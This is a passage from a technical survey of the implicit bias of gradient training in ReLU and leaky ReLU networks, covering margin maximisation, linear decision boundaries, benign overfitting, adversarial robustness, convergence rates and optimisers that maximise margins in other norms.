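Lyu, Wang and colleagues illustrate the construction in the plane with α = 1/2. Their figure marks the three added points with crosses and shows the linear classifier that training is biased towards, even though its margin is suboptimal. They trained a network on this example with initial weights at 0.001 times a standard scale, and its decision boundary was a straight line, as expected.

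The proof relies on an extreme outlier. If there are 100 other points, each at distance 1 from the line along w*, and ε = 1/4 and α = 1/2, the sufficient condition in the proof requires H to be several hundred. The construction shows that the theorem for mirror-image data does not extend to all linearly separable data, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary data cause the problem.

A second example has no such outlier. Its positive examples lie along two parallel rays, with first coordinate at least ε and second coordinate 1 or −1. The negative examples lie along a third ray pointing the opposite way, with first coordinate at most −ε′ and second coordinate 0. A small constant third coordinate acts as a bias. A bent boundary can leave a much larger margin than a straight one, but in the experiment the network again learned a straight boundary. The general theorem explains this when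 there are enough positive examples and ε is much smaller than αε′.

### Assuming that the neurons agree

Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*, make an assumption about training instead of the data, namely that from some time onwards, all neurons of a leaky ReLU network have outputs of the same sign on each training example. They prove that, under this assumption, training with the logistic loss converges to a linear classifier.

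The KKT conditions show why agreement gives a straight boundary. If the network classifies every example correctly, all neurons with v_j > 0 have the same activation slope on each example, so w_j/v_j is the same unit vector p for all of them. For neurons with v_j < 0 it is another unit vector, q. The network then computes

f(x) = Aσ(p·x) − Bσ(−q·x), with A, B ≥ 0.

When p·x and q·x have the same sign, f has that sign too. When p·x > 0 > q·x, f equals (Ap + Bq)·x, and when p·x < 0 < q·x, it equals α(Ap + Bq)·x. The decision boundary is therefore the single hyperplane (Ap + Bq)·x = 0, even though f need not be linear. With ReLU, α = 0, so f is zero throughout the wedge where p·x < 0 < q·x, as in the earlier example.

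The assumption is hard to check without training the network, and Lyu, Wang and colleagues point out that it is unclear why agreement should occur. Their proof explains it for mirror-image data, where the neurons end up pointing along w* or −w*. On orthogonally separable data, each leaky ReLU neuron also moves steadily towards agreement, by the same sign argument as for ReLU. The nearly orthogonal inputs in the next section also lead to a linear boundary.

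### Spherically symmetric inputs with no margin

All the cases so far have finitely many examples and a positive margin. In *Directional Convergence Analysis under Spherically Symmetric Distribution*, Lin and Zhang (2021) consider an infinite population of inputs whose distribution is the same in every direction, labelled by the sign of w*·x. Inputs occur arbitrarily close to the boundary, so no classifier has a positive margin over the whole population. The margin problem therefore has no solution, and Lyu and Li's theorem does not apply.

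The analysis uses symmetry instead of the margin. For a single linear neuron, the contributions to the gradient perpendicular to both w and w* cancel on average, so w stays in a fixed plane and one angle describes its direction. With two hidden neurons, the motion stays in the space spanned by w₁, w₂ and w*. Lin and Zhang prove directional convergence, with a rate, for non-linear networks of this size, without assuming that the network first classifies everything correctly.

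This result does not need the loss threshold, but it assumes a very special input distribution and a network of width 2. According to Lyu, Wang and colleagues, Pellegrini and Biroli (2020) had obtained a linear classifier for very wide ReLU networks under the same symmetry. They used infinite data and the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once an example's margin is large enough.

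## High-dimensional data: nearly linear classifiers, test error and robustness

On orthogonally separable data, the signs of the inner products between inputs determine the classifier. If the inner products are small enough compared with the squared lengths of the inputs, their signs no longer matter and the labels can be arbitrary. Random vectors in high dimension meet this condition. For example, two independent standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions have squared lengths close to d, but an inner product of order √d.

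### Why every example becomes a support vector

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, study leaky ReLU networks with slope α. They train only the hidden layer and fix the output weights at ±1/√m, where m is the width. Let R_min and R_max be the smallest and largest input lengths, R their ratio, and β the largest |x_i·x_k| over all pairs of different examples. Their near-orthogonality condition is

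R_min² ≥ (3/α³) R² n β.

The KKT conditions are then almost solvable by hand. They make each w_j equal to ±(1/√m) Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij x_i, where s_ij is the slope of neuron j's activation on example i. Let A_i be the average of λ_i s_ij over all neurons, a measure of how much of x_i the weights contain. The margin of each example comes mostly from its own term:

αR_min² A_i − β Σ_{k≠i} A_k ≤ q_i ≤ R_max² A_i + β Σ_{k≠i} A_k.

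The example with the largest A_i has a positive multiplier, so its margin is exactly 1, and the left-hand inequality gives A_i ≤ 3/(2αR_min²). If another example had a multiplier of zero, its own A would also be zero, and the right-hand inequality would limit its margin to 3nβ/(2αR_min²), which is at most 1/2. This would violate the constraint that every margin is at least 1. Every example is therefore a support vector.

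For Gaussian inputs and a fixed α, the condition holds once d is of order n² log n, but the constants are large. With 100 examples and α = 1/2, it requires nearly 10^8 dimensions.

### A linear boundary from any starting point

Because each example's own term dominates, every neuron with a positive output weight has a positive input on all positive examples and a negative input on all negative ones. All these neurons therefore have the same weights,

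w_j = (1/√m) (Σ_{y_i = +1} λ_i x_i − α Σ_{y_i = −1} λ_i x_i),

and the neurons with negative output weights share a second vector. The hidden-weight matrix, whose rows are the w_j, has rank at most two. This is the agreement between neurons that Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson had to assume, and it again makes the decision boundary a single hyperplane through the origin.

Frei and colleagues also prove that the margin problem has only one KKT point on such data, the global optimum. Gradient flow brings the loss below Lyu and Li's threshold from any starting point and at any width, provided both output signs occur. All five claims about margin maximisation therefore hold here. The direction converges, its limit is globally optimal, and solving a convex problem with two unknown vectors gives the classifier.

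The boundary need not be the maximum-margin separator. In one example, two orthogonal inputs of length 1 have opposite labels, α = 0.1, and there are nine neurons with positive output weights for every one with a negative weight. The boundary is perpendicular to 1.01x₁ − 1.74x₂, whereas the maximum-margin boundary is perpendicular to x₁ − x₂. Its margin is 71% of the largest possible, while the general theorem guarantees only 22%. With equal numbers of the two kinds of neuron, the guaranteed fraction is (1 + α)/2.

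A linear boundary can do no better than chance on new data. Suppose the inputs form four clusters centred at μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are orthogonal and equally long. The first two clusters have label +1 and the other two have label −1. Every linear classifier then has a test error of 50%. If the dimension is high enough for the training inputs to be nearly orthogonal, the network fits all of them, but its test error tends to 50% whatever the network's width.

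### What changes with ReLU

Because inactive ReLU neurons receive no gradient, the neurons' weights need not align. Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, measured the difference by the stable rank of the hidden weights, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank never exceeds the rank, and tiny singular values barely affect it.

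They analyse gradient descent with finite steps, again training only the hidden layer, and group neurons into separate matrices by the sign of their output weights. Their near-orthogonality condition has the same form as before, with unspecified constants.

For leaky ReLU, the stable rank of each matrix tends to 1. After a certain number of steps, all neurons with the same output sign have the same activation slope on every example. From then on they receive identical updates, so the differences between their weights stay fixed while their norms grow like log t.

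For ReLU, Kou and colleagues prove only that the stable rank stays below a constant. On exactly orthogonal inputs, it tends to about 2. A neuron with a positive output weight that starts active on a positive example stays active on it, and one that starts inactive gets no gradient from it. At random initialisation, each neuron is active on about half the positive examples, and its pre-activations on those examples grow together. Measured along the examples, the weights therefore approach a multiple of a random matrix of zeros and ones, which has a stable rank close to 2 when it is large.

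The inactive neurons also lower the margin. If the inputs have equal length, half as many neurons must produce the same output on each example, which doubles the squared norm of the weights. The normalised margin is then about 71% of the maximum. This limit is a KKT point but not a local optimum. Making an inactive neuron slightly active on an example of its own class raises that example's margin in proportion to the change, while the squared norm grows only with the square of the change. Near-orthogonality thus guarantees a global optimum for leaky ReLU but not for ReLU.

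For both activations, Kou and colleagues prove that the normalised margins of all training examples become equal. An example's margin q_i grows at a rate roughly proportional to e^(−q_i), so smaller margins catch up. All margins end up within a bounded distance of log t, and the remaining differences vanish after division by a norm of order log t. For leaky ReLU, their conclusion that the limit is a KKT point depends on the direction converging, which needs a separate proof for gradient descent with a finite step size.

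The scale of the initial weights seems to matter more in practice than these theorems suggest. For smoothed versions of leaky ReLU, Frei and colleagues prove that one step of gradient descent from sufficiently small weights reduces the stable rank from order min(m, d) to a constant. They also trained ReLU networks with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, whose images are far from orthogonal. The stable rank never fell below 74 in a million steps with a standard initialisation, but it fell to 3.25 with initial weights 50 times smaller. Training and test accuracy were almost the same in both cases.

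### Fitting wrong labels without spoiling the test error

When every training example is a support vector, the mislabelled examples are support vectors too. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) show that a classifier can fit these wrong labels and still predict new examples well, which is called benign overfitting.

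The proof uses only the form of the decision boundary. On nearly orthogonal data, the boundary of every KKT point is perpendicular to a vector Σ_i c_i y_i x_i, where the coefficients c_i are positive and the largest is at most τ times the smallest. As the inner products shrink and the lengths become equal, τ tends to 1/α² for these KKT points and to 1 for the maximum-margin linear classifier.

Consider the plain sum Σ_i y_i x_i. Let each input be μ or −μ, according to its true label, plus standard Gaussian noise z_i, and flip a fraction η of the training labels. The sum is then about

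(1 − 2η)nμ + Σ_i y_i z_i.

When d = 10^8, n = 100, ‖μ‖ = 100 and η = 0.1, the first term contributes about 800,000 against the given label of a mislabelled training example. The example's own noise contributes ‖z_i‖² ≈ 10^8 in favour of that label, so the classifier reproduces the wrong label. A new input's noise is not part of the sum. The first term contributes about 800,000 in favour of its true label, and the remaining random terms have a standard deviation of about 100,000, so the prediction is almost always right.

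In general, fitting the noise requires d to be much larger than n‖μ‖², while predicting well requires n‖μ‖⁴ to be much larger than d. The theorems cover several nearly orthogonal clusters, and also inputs where a single coordinate with high variance determines the label. For k clusters, the test error against equally noisy labels is at most

η + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Ck²d)),

where μ is the shortest cluster centre and C is a constant. The bound does not depend on the width of the network.

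The theorems allow noise rates η up to 0.49 for the linear classifier but only 0.49α² for leaky ReLU, which is 12% at α = 1/2 and 0.5% at α = 0.1. The limit is lower for leaky ReLU because mislabelled examples might have coefficients τ times as large as the others, and would then cancel the signal once η reached 1/(1 + τ). This worst case is probably too pessimistic. On orthogonal inputs of equal length, with equal numbers of neurons of each sign, all the coefficients are equal, so τ is 1.

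### A larger margin can mean less robustness

Averaging many examples also makes a classifier sensitive to changes in many directions. Maximising the margin of a linear classifier also maximises its robustness to small changes in the input, but these two goals can conflict for a network.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate the conflict with d orthogonal inputs of length √d, half of them labelled +1. They compare two ReLU networks that have one neuron per example and output weights v_j equal to the labels y_j. One has input weights w_j = 2x_j/d and a bias of −1 in every neuron, and the other has w_j = x_j/d and no biases. Both give every example a margin of exactly 1.

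| For d = 10,000 and inputs of length 100 | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Change in an input that flips its class | At least 50 | 2.83 is enough |
| ‖θ‖² after balancing the layers | About 20,000 | 200 |

With the biases, each input activates one neuron and is far from activating the others. Without them, each input lies on the boundary of being active for every other neuron. A small step towards all the inputs of the opposite class then activates half the network at once. But the biases account for almost all of the first network's norm, so the fragile network has a normalised margin 100 times as large. (It is not itself a KKT point when the biases are trainable.)

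The theorem covers ReLU networks of any width with both layers and the biases trained. It assumes n inputs of length √d, where n is at most (d + 1)/(3(β + 1)), and comparable numbers of positive and negative examples. At every KKT point, some positive multiple of Σ_i y_i x_i, with length O(√(d/n)), flips the predicted class of every training example when it is subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones. Yet if no inner product between distinct inputs exceeds cd in absolute value for some c < 1, there is a network of width n that classifies the data correctly and withstands any change to an input of length up to (1 − c)√d/4.

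For a positive example, the attack subtracts the vector, which lowers the inputs to neurons with positive output weights and raises the inputs to those with negative output weights. Some of these neurons with negative output weights may be inactive at first, but near-orthogonality limits how far below zero their inputs can be. Once these inputs reach zero, all the neurons with negative output weights reduce the output together.

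If n is proportional to d and the inner products stay bounded, the length of the harmful change stays bounded as d grows. For random inputs on the sphere, the theorem applies with n of order √d/log d, and the harmful change then has length of order d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

The assumption on n excludes datasets with more examples than dimensions. Vardi and colleagues tested such datasets in experiments, using up to d^1.5 random examples in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. After training, at least 92% of the examples had margins within 10% of the smallest, and a single small perturbation flipped the network's predictions on all of these. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. These results describe networks at or near the limit, while Smorodinsky and colleagues study how fast robustness improves as networks approach it.

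### Clusters: good test error, poor robustness

A perturbation that works on training examples might fail on new ones. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new examples by assuming the data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d. Examples from the same cluster can have large inner products, so the training set can be much larger than d.

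With at least k(log d)² training examples, every KKT point of the ReLU margin problem classifies new examples correctly with high probability. That number is close to the minimum, since no method can learn a cluster missing from the training data. But if both classes contain a fixed fraction of the clusters, a single perturbation of length O(√(d/k)) changes the predicted class of almost every new example. This perturbation depends only on the cluster centres, so it works against every network that gradient flow can reach. A network with one neuron per cluster and suitable biases classifies the data equally well and withstands perturbations of length √d/8.

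If the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour rule is robust too, because changing its prediction requires moving an input a distance of order √d. The weakness therefore comes from the trained network, not the data.

The theorem assumes clean labels, and its explicit condition is strict. With noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, the condition requires about 1.4 million dimensions even for two orthogonal clusters. The gap in robustness matters only when there are many clusters, and the condition then requires still more dimensions or less noise.

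### Robustness from a different activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, trace the weakness to what individual neurons learn and propose a different activation. They consider K clusters with orthonormal centres μ_k, so their distances must be multiplied by √d for comparison with those above. They conjecture that a ReLU network trained from small weights learns a multiple of

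F(x) = σ(Σ_+ μ_k·x) − σ(Σ_− μ_k·x),

where the sums run over the positive and the negative clusters. Each class then has only one direction, the average of its centres. At a positive centre, F equals 1. Moving against all the positive centres and towards all the negative ones at once lowers it by √K per unit of distance, so a change of about 1/√K flips the class.

Their network, called pReLU, replaces each neuron's output by

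v_j σ(w_j·x)^p / ‖w_j‖^(p−1).

For p = 1 this is ReLU, and the network is homogeneous of degree 2 for every p. A larger p penalises the angle between a neuron and an input. While the weights are small, balanced neurons with positive output weights climb the function

G_p(u) = Σ_k y_k σ(u·μ_k)^p

on the unit sphere, just as ReLU neurons climb G. At a single positive centre, G_p is 1. At the average direction of K₊ positive centres it is K₊^(1−p/2), which for six centres is 2.45 when p = 1 but only 0.41 when p = 3. ReLU therefore favours the average, while p = 3 favours individual centres.

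A network with one direction per cluster and p ≥ 2 still classifies correctly under input changes of size up to nearly √2/2 ≈ 0.71. For 100 clusters, the ReLU classifier F fails under changes of size about 0.1.

In 2024, Min and Vidal proved only part of the argument about early alignment. In experiments with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, networks with p = 1 and p = 3 learned approximately the predicted functions. When networks were trained to tell even from odd handwritten digits, larger values of p also made them more robust, although their neurons did not learn individual digits. Increasing p may therefore be useful on real images, but the mechanism there is less clear.

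Two later papers supplied proofs. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, show that for exactly orthogonal clusters, gradient descent from small weights makes each ReLU neuron a nearly equal average of cluster centres. They train only the hidden layer, and their analysis covers finite training times. The resulting network is vulnerable to input changes of order √(d/k) in the original scale. If the training labels identify the cluster instead of only the class, the same kind of network learns the centres separately and can withstand changes of order √d. Finer labels are therefore another remedy, and they don't require changing the activation.

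Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove that for pReLU with p > 2, gradient flow learns a nearly optimal robust classifier when the clusters are tight enough. No classifier can reliably withstand changes to the input of length √2/2, because in high dimension, clusters with opposite labels lie close to parallel hyperplanes √2 apart. The theorem requires small, balanced initial weights, a further condition on the initialisation, and equal numbers of examples from each cluster. It also uses the squared loss, because the late phase of training is harder to analyse with the exponential or logistic loss.

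## Finite steps, random batches and the speed of convergence

Most guarantees about direction so far concern gradient flow, but real training takes finite steps, usually on random batches of examples. Researchers have proved much less about such training for ReLU networks, and the known rates of convergence in direction are extremely slow.

### What a kink does to a finite step

Gradient flow lowers the loss at rate ‖∇ℒ‖². A finite step does almost as well if the gradient changes little along the way. Suppose that the curvature of the loss (the norm of its matrix of second derivatives) is at most s along the step. Then

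ℒ(θ − η∇ℒ) ≤ ℒ(θ) − η(1 − sη/2)‖∇ℒ(θ)‖².

If the gradient of the loss is Lipschitz with constant s and the step size η is well below 1/s, each gradient descent step lowers the loss by nearly η‖∇ℒ‖², and a proof for gradient flow often still works with small corrections. At a kink in the loss the gradient jumps, so no finite s satisfies the Lipschitz condition there.

A single ReLU neuron is enough to show the problem. Its output weight is fixed at 1, its hidden weight is a number w, and it is trained on the inputs 1 and −1, both labelled −1. The exponential loss is 1 + e^|w|, which has a kink at its minimum, w = 0. Gradient flow reaches this minimum and stops, but a finite step can overshoot it and raise the loss. From w = 0.01, a step with η = 0.1 leads to w ≈ −0.09 and raises the loss from 2.01 to 2.10. Without the kink, one would expect the loss to fall by about 0.10. With a smaller η,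 the loss still rises from any start with |w| below about η/2.

Lyu and Li left the non-smooth case open because their proof needs a guaranteed fall in the loss at every step, and they knew of no inequality that ensures this for functions with kinks.

### Smooth networks and growing steps

They extended their theorem to gradient descent when the outputs are twice continuously differentiable in θ, except at θ = 0. Like Nacson and colleagues' smoothness assumption, this condition rules out both ReLU and squared ReLU, but it allows σ(z) = z² and powers of ReLU above 2. As before, the exponential loss must fall below 1 at some step t₀.

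For such networks, the curvature shrinks along with the loss. The second derivatives of ℒ contain the weights e^(−q_i) multiplied by squared gradients of the margins, which are of order ‖θ‖^(2L−2). Since ‖θ‖^L is of order log(1/ℒ), the curvature is at most of order ℒ (log 1/ℒ)^(2−2/L). Lyu and Li's step-size rule is that the steps must have an infinite sum and, once the loss is small, satisfy

η(t) ≤ C / (ℒ (log 1/ℒ)^(3−2/L)),

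where C depends on the network, the data and the state at t₀. A small enough constant step meets this condition throughout. Much larger steps become possible later: for L = 2, the limit on η rises 250-fold as the loss falls from 10^(−3) to 10^(−6).

The step-size limit is smaller than the inverse curvature by a factor of log(1/ℒ), which controls the accumulated error. By Pythagoras' theorem, a finite step perpendicular to θ makes θ slightly longer, and this extra length lowers the smoothed margin, an effect that doesn't occur in gradient flow. Lyu and Li therefore use a modified margin that rises a little more slowly than the smoothed one, by enough to offset these errors. The modified margin never decreases after t₀, and its ratio to the normalised margin is 1 − O(1/log(1/ℒ)).

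The rest of the proof then works, so every limit point is the direction of a KKT point, and the earlier rates for the loss and the norm hold with the sum of the step sizes in place of t. The theorem does not show that there is only one limit point, since Ji and Telgarsky's uniqueness proof is for gradient flow.

### Leaky ReLU: past the kinks in one step

*Directional Convergence, Benign Overfitting of Gradient Descent* (Hashimoto, May 2025) proves that gradient descent converges in direction on two-layer leaky ReLU networks of any fixed width. The theorem covers the exponential loss with a constant step size. Only the hidden layer is trained, and the output weights are fixed at ±1/√m, where m is the width.

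The proof requires that, from some step onwards, each neuron's input is positive on the examples of one class and negative on those of the other, with the sign of its output weight determining which class is which. The KKT points for nearly orthogonal data have the same property. After that step, no neuron's input changes sign on any training example, so the network's outputs on the training data are linear in the trained weights. If η times the squared largest singular value of the resulting feature matrix is below 2, the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin solution for those features, and the loss is O(1/t). The decision boundary is a hyperplane through the origin.

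Hashimoto gives two sets of conditions that lead to this agreement. Both write each input as x_i = y_i μ + z_i, with a shared signal μ and individual noise z_i. In the strong-signal case, the signal is large enough that (y_i x_i)·(y_k x_k) is never negative. To see why this helps, follow the quantity v_j y_k w_j·x_k, which is positive when neuron j agrees with the label of example k. One step changes it by

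(η/m) Σ_i g_i s_ij (y_i x_i)·(y_k x_k),

where g_i is the weight of example i in the gradient and s_ij ≥ α is the activation slope. No term is negative, and the term i = k is at least (η/m) g_k α‖x_k‖². If the initial weights are small enough compared with η, the first step therefore makes every neuron agree with every label, and later steps only strengthen the agreement. For ReLU, α = 0 and the guaranteed increase disappears.

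The step size also has an upper limit, η(n‖μ‖² + R²) < 1, where R is the length of the longest noise vector. If there are 100 examples, the signal and noise have length 1, and the cosine between them is at most 0.1, then η must be below 1/101. With η = 0.009, α = 0.5 and 100 neurons, every initial weight vector must be shorter than about 0.0004. For fixed initial weights, making η very small violates the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem is not an approximation to gradient flow.

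The second set of conditions covers weak signals and nearly orthogonal inputs, similar to those of Frei and colleagues and Kou and colleagues. It requires small initial weights and ηR² below about 1/6. On such data, Hashimoto proves the directional convergence that Kou and colleagues needed for their conclusion about KKT points. Hashimoto also uses the limiting direction to prove benign overfitting.

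### Random batches late in training

*The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (Schechtman and Schreuder, 2025) covers networks of any depth that use ReLU itself. It allows random batches and a constant step size, with the exponential or logistic loss. At a kink, the algorithm may use whichever derivative the software's backpropagation returns.

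They prove that, with probability 1, the distance between θ/‖θ‖ and the set of critical directions of the normalised margin tends to zero. If the derivatives come from the Clarke subdifferentials, these critical directions are exactly the directions of KKT points. Every limit point of θ/‖θ‖ is then the direction of a KKT point but, as in Lyu and Li's theorem, θ/‖θ‖ itself need not converge.

Constant steps work here because their effect on the direction shrinks over time. A step changes θ by an amount of order ηℒ‖θ‖^(L−1), so it turns the direction by at most order ηℒ‖θ‖^(L−2). For L = 2, this effective step is ηℒ. With the full-batch rate ℒ ≈ 1/(t log t), the effective steps tend to zero, but their sum diverges, growing like log log t. Schechtman and Schreuder prove the corresponding facts for random batches. They show that ‖θ‖^L is of order log t, and that the effective steps shrink at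 least as fast as some power of t but have an infinite sum. The random errors average out, and the direction approximately follows a flow that increases the normalised margin on the unit sphere. This argument does not require the loss to fall at every step, so it can apply even where the network has kinks.

Its main assumption, that the normalised margin stays above a fixed positive level from some step onwards, is strong. Lyu and Li instead derive this from the loss being below the threshold at a single moment. With random batches and kinks, a later step might make the network misclassify an example again, and nobody has a general argument to rule this out. No one can verify the assumption from a finite training run either. While it holds, the constant step can be any size.

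### Why the decision boundary moves so slowly

For their two-neuron network, Smorodinsky and colleagues prove both convergence and its rate. The network is

f(x) = σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂),

and it has to give −1 a negative output and 1 a positive one. Gradient descent on the average exponential loss changes only the four hidden parameters. The direction of (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) tends to that of (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which puts the decision boundary at zero, as far as possible from both inputs.

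The analysis starts when the average loss is below 0.5. After finitely many more steps, the first neuron is active only on x = 1 and the second only on x = −1. If the step size η is small enough, this pattern persists, so later steps do not cross a kink. The margin of x = 1 is q₁ = w₁ + b₁, and that of x = −1 is q₂ = b₂ − w₂. Each step adds ½ηe^(−q₁) to both w₁ and b₁. It also adds ½ηe^(−q₂) to b₂ and subtracts the same amount from w₂.

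The quantities c₁ = w₁ − b₁ and c₂ = w₂ + b₂ therefore never change. Each step raises each margin q by ηe^(−q), so e^q grows by about η. Both margins approach ln(ηt), and the gap between them tends to zero.

Where both neurons are active, f(x) = (w₁ − w₂)x − (b₂ − b₁), so the decision boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

In terms of the margins and the two constants, the numerator is ½(q₂ − q₁) + ½(c₁ + c₂), which tends to ½(c₁ + c₂). The denominator is ½(q₁ + q₂) + ½(c₁ − c₂), which grows like ln(ηt). Hence

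x* ≈ (c₁ + c₂)/(2 ln(ηt)).

The initial imbalance between the neurons persists but becomes small relative to the growing weights. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that the error is of exact order 1/ln t for every step size up to 0.5 and almost every starting point with loss below 0.5. The exceptions are starting points with c₁ + c₂ = 0.

Slow growth of the weights alone does not prove this. In the earlier linear example with two symmetric points, the weights also grow like log t, but the direction's error falls like t^(−16) because the numerator decays.

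For initial weights w₁ = 2.8 and w₂ = −0.4, zero initial biases and η = 0.3, the formulas give x* ≈ 1.2/(ln(0.3t) + 1.6). The boundary is within 0.1 of the optimum after about 110,000 steps, within 0.05 after about 18 billion, and within 0.01 after about 9 × 10^51. Once t is large, reducing the error tenfold requires raising the number of steps to roughly the tenth power.

Smorodinsky and colleagues also prove a lower bound for starts of this kind, with w₁ between 2.7 and 3, w₂ between −0.5 and 0, and zero biases:

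x* ≥ 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)) for all t ≥ 7/η.

This is well below the estimate above, but it still means that the error cannot reach 0.001 before step 4 × 10^84 when η = 0.3.

With zero biases, as in the common He initialisation, the boundary starts exactly at the optimum. Training first moves it away and then brings it back at the logarithmic rate. Of 10,000 random trials with η = 0.05, 2,368 reached a small loss, essentially those with w₁ > 0 > w₂ at the start. In about 10% of the successful trials, the numerator tends to a value of magnitude 1 or more. Reducing the error to 0.01 then requires a denominator of about 100 or more, and so roughly 10^43 steps or more.

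Training the output weights as well slows convergence. Under gradient flow, c₁ and c₂ remain constant, but the weights grow only like √(log t), and the same calculation gives an error of order 1/√(log t).

### Large steps lower the loss faster

A larger step is an obvious thing to try. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks*, analyse full-batch training with the logistic loss, fixed output signs and smooth activations such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. With a large step, the loss often oscillates at first. Once it falls below a threshold inversely proportional to the step size, it decreases at every later step. Below a stricter threshold, the loss is of order 1/t, the norm is of order log t, and the normalised margin converges. (These networks are close to homogeneous of degree 1.)

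Cai and colleagues prove that the oscillation ends if the data are linearly separable and the activation's slope is bounded away from zero. When the step size η is large, the oscillating phase lasts at most a number of steps proportional to η, and afterwards the loss is of order 1/(ηt). If η is proportional to the total number of steps T, the final loss is of order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors. If the loss has to fall at every step, gradient descent cannot in general do better than order 1/T.

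This improves the direction much less. After a million steps, the loss might be 10^(−12) instead of 10^(−6), but log(1/ℒ), which governs the size of the weights, would only double. If the error in direction is inversely proportional to the norm, as for the two-neuron network, that error halves at best. Cai and colleagues prove that the normalised margin converges, but not that the direction does. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, Wu and colleagues showed in 2023 that the direction converges to the maximum-margin separator for any constant step.

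Cai and colleagues trained a four-layer GELU network, which the theorem does not cover, on 6,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. The loss oscillated early on with a step size of 0.2, but not with 0.005. The normalised margin rose and levelled off in both runs, and the larger step size gave better test accuracy.

Two papers from 2026 extend the loss results to random batches and several classes. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-Entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any constant step size, the smallest expected loss over the first t steps is of order 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. The paper defines a stable region of low loss in which the loss falls on average at each step. A random batch can push the network out of this region, but with high probability the network returns within a bounded number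 of steps, and exits become rarer as the loss falls.

*SGD with Large Learning Rates* (Emmanouilidis, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that once the loss is below δ/3 times the stable region's threshold, the network stays in the region permanently with probability at least 1 − δ. If the learning rate η is proportional to the step budget T, the final loss is of order 1/T². The bound on this loss is proportional to 1/δ, so raising the confidence from 90% to 99% makes it ten times larger.

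Both papers assume linearly separable data and a smooth activation whose slope stays between 1/(1 + γ) and 1, where γ is the margin of the data. When γ = 0.1, the slope must stay between about 0.91 and 1, so the network is nearly linear. The November paper's experiment used a 16-neuron network with activation 0.95z + 0.05 tanh(z) on features from a pretrained image model. The loss fell at about the predicted rate, but this is little evidence about ReLU networks. Neither paper proves a theorem about the direction of the weights.

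### Dividing the step by the loss

Normalised gradient descent divides the step size by the current loss, much as Lyu and Li did in their long MNIST run. With the exponential loss, this is the same as gradient descent on log ℒ with a constant step size.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, bound the loss of a linear classifier trained with steps of η/ℒ. For inputs of length at most 1, the average of the weight vectors after 1/γ² steps has loss at most exp(−γ²η/4), however large η is. With γ = 0.1 and η = 100,000, a hundred steps bring the loss below 10^(−108). They obtain similar bounds for certain two-layer networks on linearly separable data. A small loss does not guarantee a good direction, because once a weight vector separates the data, making it longer lowers the loss. Constant steps can fail with the exponential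 loss, whose gradient is unbounded on misclassified examples, and Zhang and colleagues cite a separable dataset on which large constant steps never converge.

With smaller normalised steps, the direction of a linear classifier improves much faster. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite proofs that the margin comes within order 1/t of its maximum after t steps, so shrinking the gap tenfold takes ten times as many steps. For smooth homogeneous networks, Lyu and Li's rule permits steps close to 1/ℒ. With L = 2 and the largest steps it permits, log(1/ℒ) grows like √t instead of log t, and every limit point of the parameters' direction is still the direction of a KKT point.

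No comparable guarantee is known for ReLU networks. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps can overshoot, preventing convergence or switching neurons off permanently. They also note that accelerated methods may not share the implicit bias of plain gradient descent, and optimisers such as Adam and Muon can maximise a different margin.

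## Other optimisers maximise other margins

The Euclidean norm in the margin problem comes from gradient descent. Other training methods measure the size of a step differently, and many of them lead to KKT points of a margin problem with a different norm. Adam and Muon, both widely used to train language models, are examples, although in both cases the norm depends on a tiny constant in the algorithm.

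### Steepest descent in a chosen norm

Steepest descent takes the step u of norm 1 that minimises u·∇ℒ, the first-order change in the loss. The step therefore depends on the choice of norm.

| Norm | Steepest step | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Along −∇ℒ | Gradient descent |
| Largest coordinate (ℓ∞) | Every weight moves by the same amount, against the sign of its gradient | Sign descent |
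| Sum of absolute values (ℓ₁) | Only the weight with the largest gradient moves | Coordinate descent |
| Spectral (largest singular value of a matrix) | −UVᵀ, where the gradient is UΣVᵀ | Muon, without momentum and with exact arithmetic |

The standard version multiplies this step by the dual norm of the gradient, which is the largest value of u·∇ℒ over all u of norm 1. With infinitely small steps, this factor changes the speed of training but not the path the parameters take.

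The methods differ even on a single training example, x = (2, 1) with label +1. The loss gradient of a linear classifier always points along −(2, 1), so from w = 0 gradient descent moves along (2, 1), sign descent along (1, 1) and coordinate descent along (1, 0). Scaled to a margin of 1, these directions give (2/5, 1/5), (1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 0), which are the smallest separators with that margin in the ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms, respectively.

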